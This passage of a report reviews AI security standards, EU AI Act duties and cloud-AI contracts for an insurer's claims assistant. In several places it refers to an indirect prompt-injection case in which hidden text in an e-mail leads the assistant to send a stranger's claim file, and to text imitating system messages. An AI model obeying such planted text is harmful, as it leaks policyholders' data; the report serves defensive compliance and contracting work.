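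The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, names who is responsible for each duty. Both the developer and the system operator, which is the organisation that deploys the system, have to check and sanitise data and inputs. A developer that offers an interface to outside customers has to protect it against attacks, for instance with rate limits. The system operator has to log system and user actions. ETSI, a standards body, has turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223.

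OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, publishes the best-known list of risks for language-model applications. The current edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dated 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs). Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. That agreement supports putting permission checks ahead of better detectors.

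The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications describes risks and suggests remedies but sets no requirements to comply with. Its numbering also changes between editions. RAND follows an older edition, in which LLM06 is sensitive information disclosure. In the 2025 edition LLM06 is excessive agency, and in the 2026 edition it is unbounded consumption, which means usage that runs up costs. A contract that requires protection against "LLM06" without naming the edition could therefore refer to any of these three risks.

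### Standards an auditor can check

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is better suited to contracts. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, including input validation, access control, agents, and logging. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for production systems and those that process personal data, and Level 3 for high-risk environments. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, so the insurer should start there. When it buys a service, it can cite individual requirements along with the version number.

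Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes the standard's requirements for agents, which include human approval for high-impact actions and permission checks while the agent runs. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to outside software, the standard also requires screening responses for indirect injection before they reach the model. If the insurer's assistant fetched its e-mails through such a tool, this requirement would cover the text about the dented door.

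A testable requirement can still be weak. OWASP's own example, v1.0-C9.4.3, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." It sets no maximum interval, so an insurer that replaced its assistant's credentials once every ten years would meet it.

OWASP's projects also disagree about what to log. A draft of the standard's logging chapter, available in a partial Japanese translation as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, called for logging metadata and filter decisions "without logging prompt or response content by default". The draft predates version 1.0, so its wording may have changed. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* lists the content of both inputs and outputs among the things to record. The insurer can largely satisfy both by keeping its structured records apart from the encrypted text of suspicious e-mails.

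The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers much more than input and output. It has 247 controls in 18 domains and a 320-item questionnaire (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A provider can publish its own answers in a public registry (Level 1) or have an outside auditor check its controls (Level 2). The insurer should ask which level a supplier has, because Level 1 is only the supplier's own account.

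Three controls concern the path of a request. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) describe them for companies that sell AI platforms:

- AIS-08 covers the interface. The guidelines ask for rate limits, input validation, key rotation, penetration tests, anomaly detection and audit logs of who used the interface.
- AIS-09 tells organisations to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary" any input that matches adversarial patterns. The guidelines call for attack simulations and a review at least once a year.
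- AIS-10 applies the same rule to output.

AIS-09 follows the words "as necessary" with a reference to the organisation's own policies, so a provider largely sets the standard an auditor will judge it by. A detector that catches 10% of adaptive attacks could satisfy the control if the provider's policy requires no more. The matrix has a separate control for prompt injection, AIS-15. Bregkou points out that the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1, a rival certification for AI agents, had no equivalent.

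Bregkou also compares the matrix with other frameworks. Of the 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. An insurer's lawyers would want to know how much of the Act a company fulfils by meeting the matrix, which these figures don't show.

### Where the documents name different parties

| Control | Microsoft's benchmark | AI Controls Matrix | UK code |
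|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | the customer on Azure | cloud provider, model maker, platform and application builder | developers and system operators |
| Protection of the model's interface | the customer on Azure | the same four | the developer that offers the interface |
| Logging | the customer on Azure | the same four, for use of their interfaces | the system operator |

The standards differ most clearly on who should check input. The AI Controls Matrix requires a company that sells an AI platform to validate input itself. Microsoft sells such a platform, but its benchmark assigns the checks to the customer. Both duties can coexist, since the benchmark covers only what customers must do and doesn't rule out duties for Microsoft. After an incident, however, each company could cite the document that assigns the checks to the other.

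The insurer's role under the matrix depends on whether it built or bought its assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) apply to a company that builds an AI application, as the insurer did, so AIS-09 covers it. If it had bought a finished assistant, it would be an "AI customer", and the guidance on AIS-09 assigns nothing to AI customers. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) still make such a company responsible for controls within its own organisation. For example, the company would have to decide which mailboxes a purchased assistant may read, because the seller can't.

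### The EU AI Act

Most logging and cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by use. For insurance, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Car claims aren't listed, so the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if the company also sold health insurance and used the assistant to help set premiums. Annex III also covers tools that score job applicants' CVs, like the one in David C's example.

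Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. An insurer that builds a high-risk assistant on a rented model is therefore both the assistant's provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it). The insurer cannot leave the duties in Articles 12 and 15 to the company that runs the model.

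Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article doesn't specify whether a blocked attack counts, but the insurer should assume it does, because a refused request for a stranger's file is good evidence of a risk.

**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Zhou and colleagues summarise it as requiring high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it mentions inputs designed to make a model err, a description that comes from research on fooling classifiers. It also refers more generally to attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use or output by exploiting its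 weaknesses, and the hidden passage fits this wording well. Article 15 only requires measures that suit the risks, so it sets no maximum attack success rate.

**Article 25** covers the supply chain. A company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The insurer would take on those duties if it bought a general-purpose assistant and used it to price health insurance. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. An insurer with a high-risk assistant could use this rule to ask for attack results and details of how the service encodes marker text, though the Act doesn't name either.

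Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report risks and serious incidents. They must also keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the model company keeps nothing under a zero-retention contract, this duty applies to the insurer's own logs. An insurer that planned to delete the text of suspicious e-mails after 30 days would have to check whether that text is part of the logs it must keep.

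None of these four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as health-insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery. Once the duties apply, providers and deployers that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

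Article 55 applies directly to the makers of the most capable models. It requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity protection, according to Zhou and colleagues. The protection covers the model and the infrastructure that runs it, so it addresses theft of the model's weights but not theft of a claim file through one customer's assistant.

Data-protection law already covers that theft. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer must secure policyholders' data and normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it. A provider that processes the data for the insurer must tell the insurer about a breach without undue delay. EU insurers above a certain size also fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover data locations, security and help with incidents. For a car insurer,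 these two laws matter more today than the AI Act.

### What the contracts promise

AWS's Customer Agreement, OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, and each company's data-processing terms, divide risk in similar ways. The table summarises the 2025 versions. Providers revise these documents often and negotiate separate terms with large customers, so the insurer has to read the version it signs.

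| | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's security duty | reasonable measures to help secure customers' content | security measures for its own systems | security measures for its own systems |
| Customer's security duty | configure the services properly and protect its account | answer for activity under its account | answer for activity under its account |
| Usual limit on liability | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
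| Notice of a data breach | without undue delay | without undue delay | without undue delay |
| Logs of prompts and responses | the customer has to turn them on | none kept under zero retention | kept for up to 30 days by default in 2025; ordinary conversations no longer kept by default |

Liability limits are low compared with the possible damage. If the insurer pays $5,000 a month for model calls, it can usually recover at most $60,000. Writing to 20,000 policyholders after a leak, at $10 each, would cost $200,000 before any fines or claims. AWS's limit can be even lower for a company that spends most of its cloud budget on storage, because it counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss.

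The insurer might recover nothing in any case. When an attacker's e-mail causes the assistant to send out a claim file, the provider's systems have worked as designed and the insurer's own code has sent the file. AWS's terms define a security incident as a breach of AWS's security, so this attack would not count as one. The duty to notify depends on the same definition, so a provider that noticed the attack would probably have no contractual duty to tell the insurer. All three companies promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over model output, but they make no similar promise about prompt injection.

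Similarly, a customer that is responsible for activity under its account will normally have to pay for what a thief does with its stolen API key, unless the provider caused the leak.

### What no instrument covers

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws with their own list of security goals. The groups included the 2025 OWASP list, NIST's risk framework, the EU AI Act and China's rules for generative AI. None requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used, though Gao and colleagues' audit had shown that some services don't run the model they advertise. Zhou and colleagues state the missing requirement as two conditions that should hold for every request *x*:

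D(S(*x*), M\*(*x*)) ≤ ε and c(S, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

M\* is the model in the contract, and S is what the provider actually runs. D measures the distance between the distributions of their answers, and ε is a small tolerance. In the second condition, c is the charge, τ is the number of tokens actually used, and π is the published price. Substituting a cheaper model violates the first condition, and billing for 3,000 hidden tokens that the model never produced violates the second.

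The comparison did not cover OWASP's 2026 list or the AI Controls Matrix. None of the ten headings in the OWASP list concerns substituted models or false billing. The matrix has a control for a "service Bill of Materials", an inventory of a service's components, but such an inventory could name the right model without proving that it answered a particular request from the insurer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers log which model, configuration and policy produced each output, and disclose these logs to customers and regulators in a form that protects privacy.

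OWASP, the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list the abuse of resources, which can inflate costs, as a risk, but none of the 50 defences in the review addresses it. Ordinary quotas, like those in PayPal's gateway, partly fill this gap.

The clauses on input handling described above also omit several controls that only a provider can build. They don't require a service to encode marker text as ordinary tokens, despite the large effect that Zhan and colleagues measured, so a provider could meet every clause and still let text in a stranger's e-mail imitate a system message. They don't set a maximum success rate for adaptive attacks or require providers to publish the rate. They also don't require notice when a detector changes or skips a request.

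The insurer can put some of this into its contract. It could name the model version, require notice before any change of model or detector, reserve the right to run statistical tests on the answers, and agree on a refund if the answers fail. A small insurer has little power to negotiate such terms, but it could favour a provider that offers them to everyone or join other insurers in asking for them.
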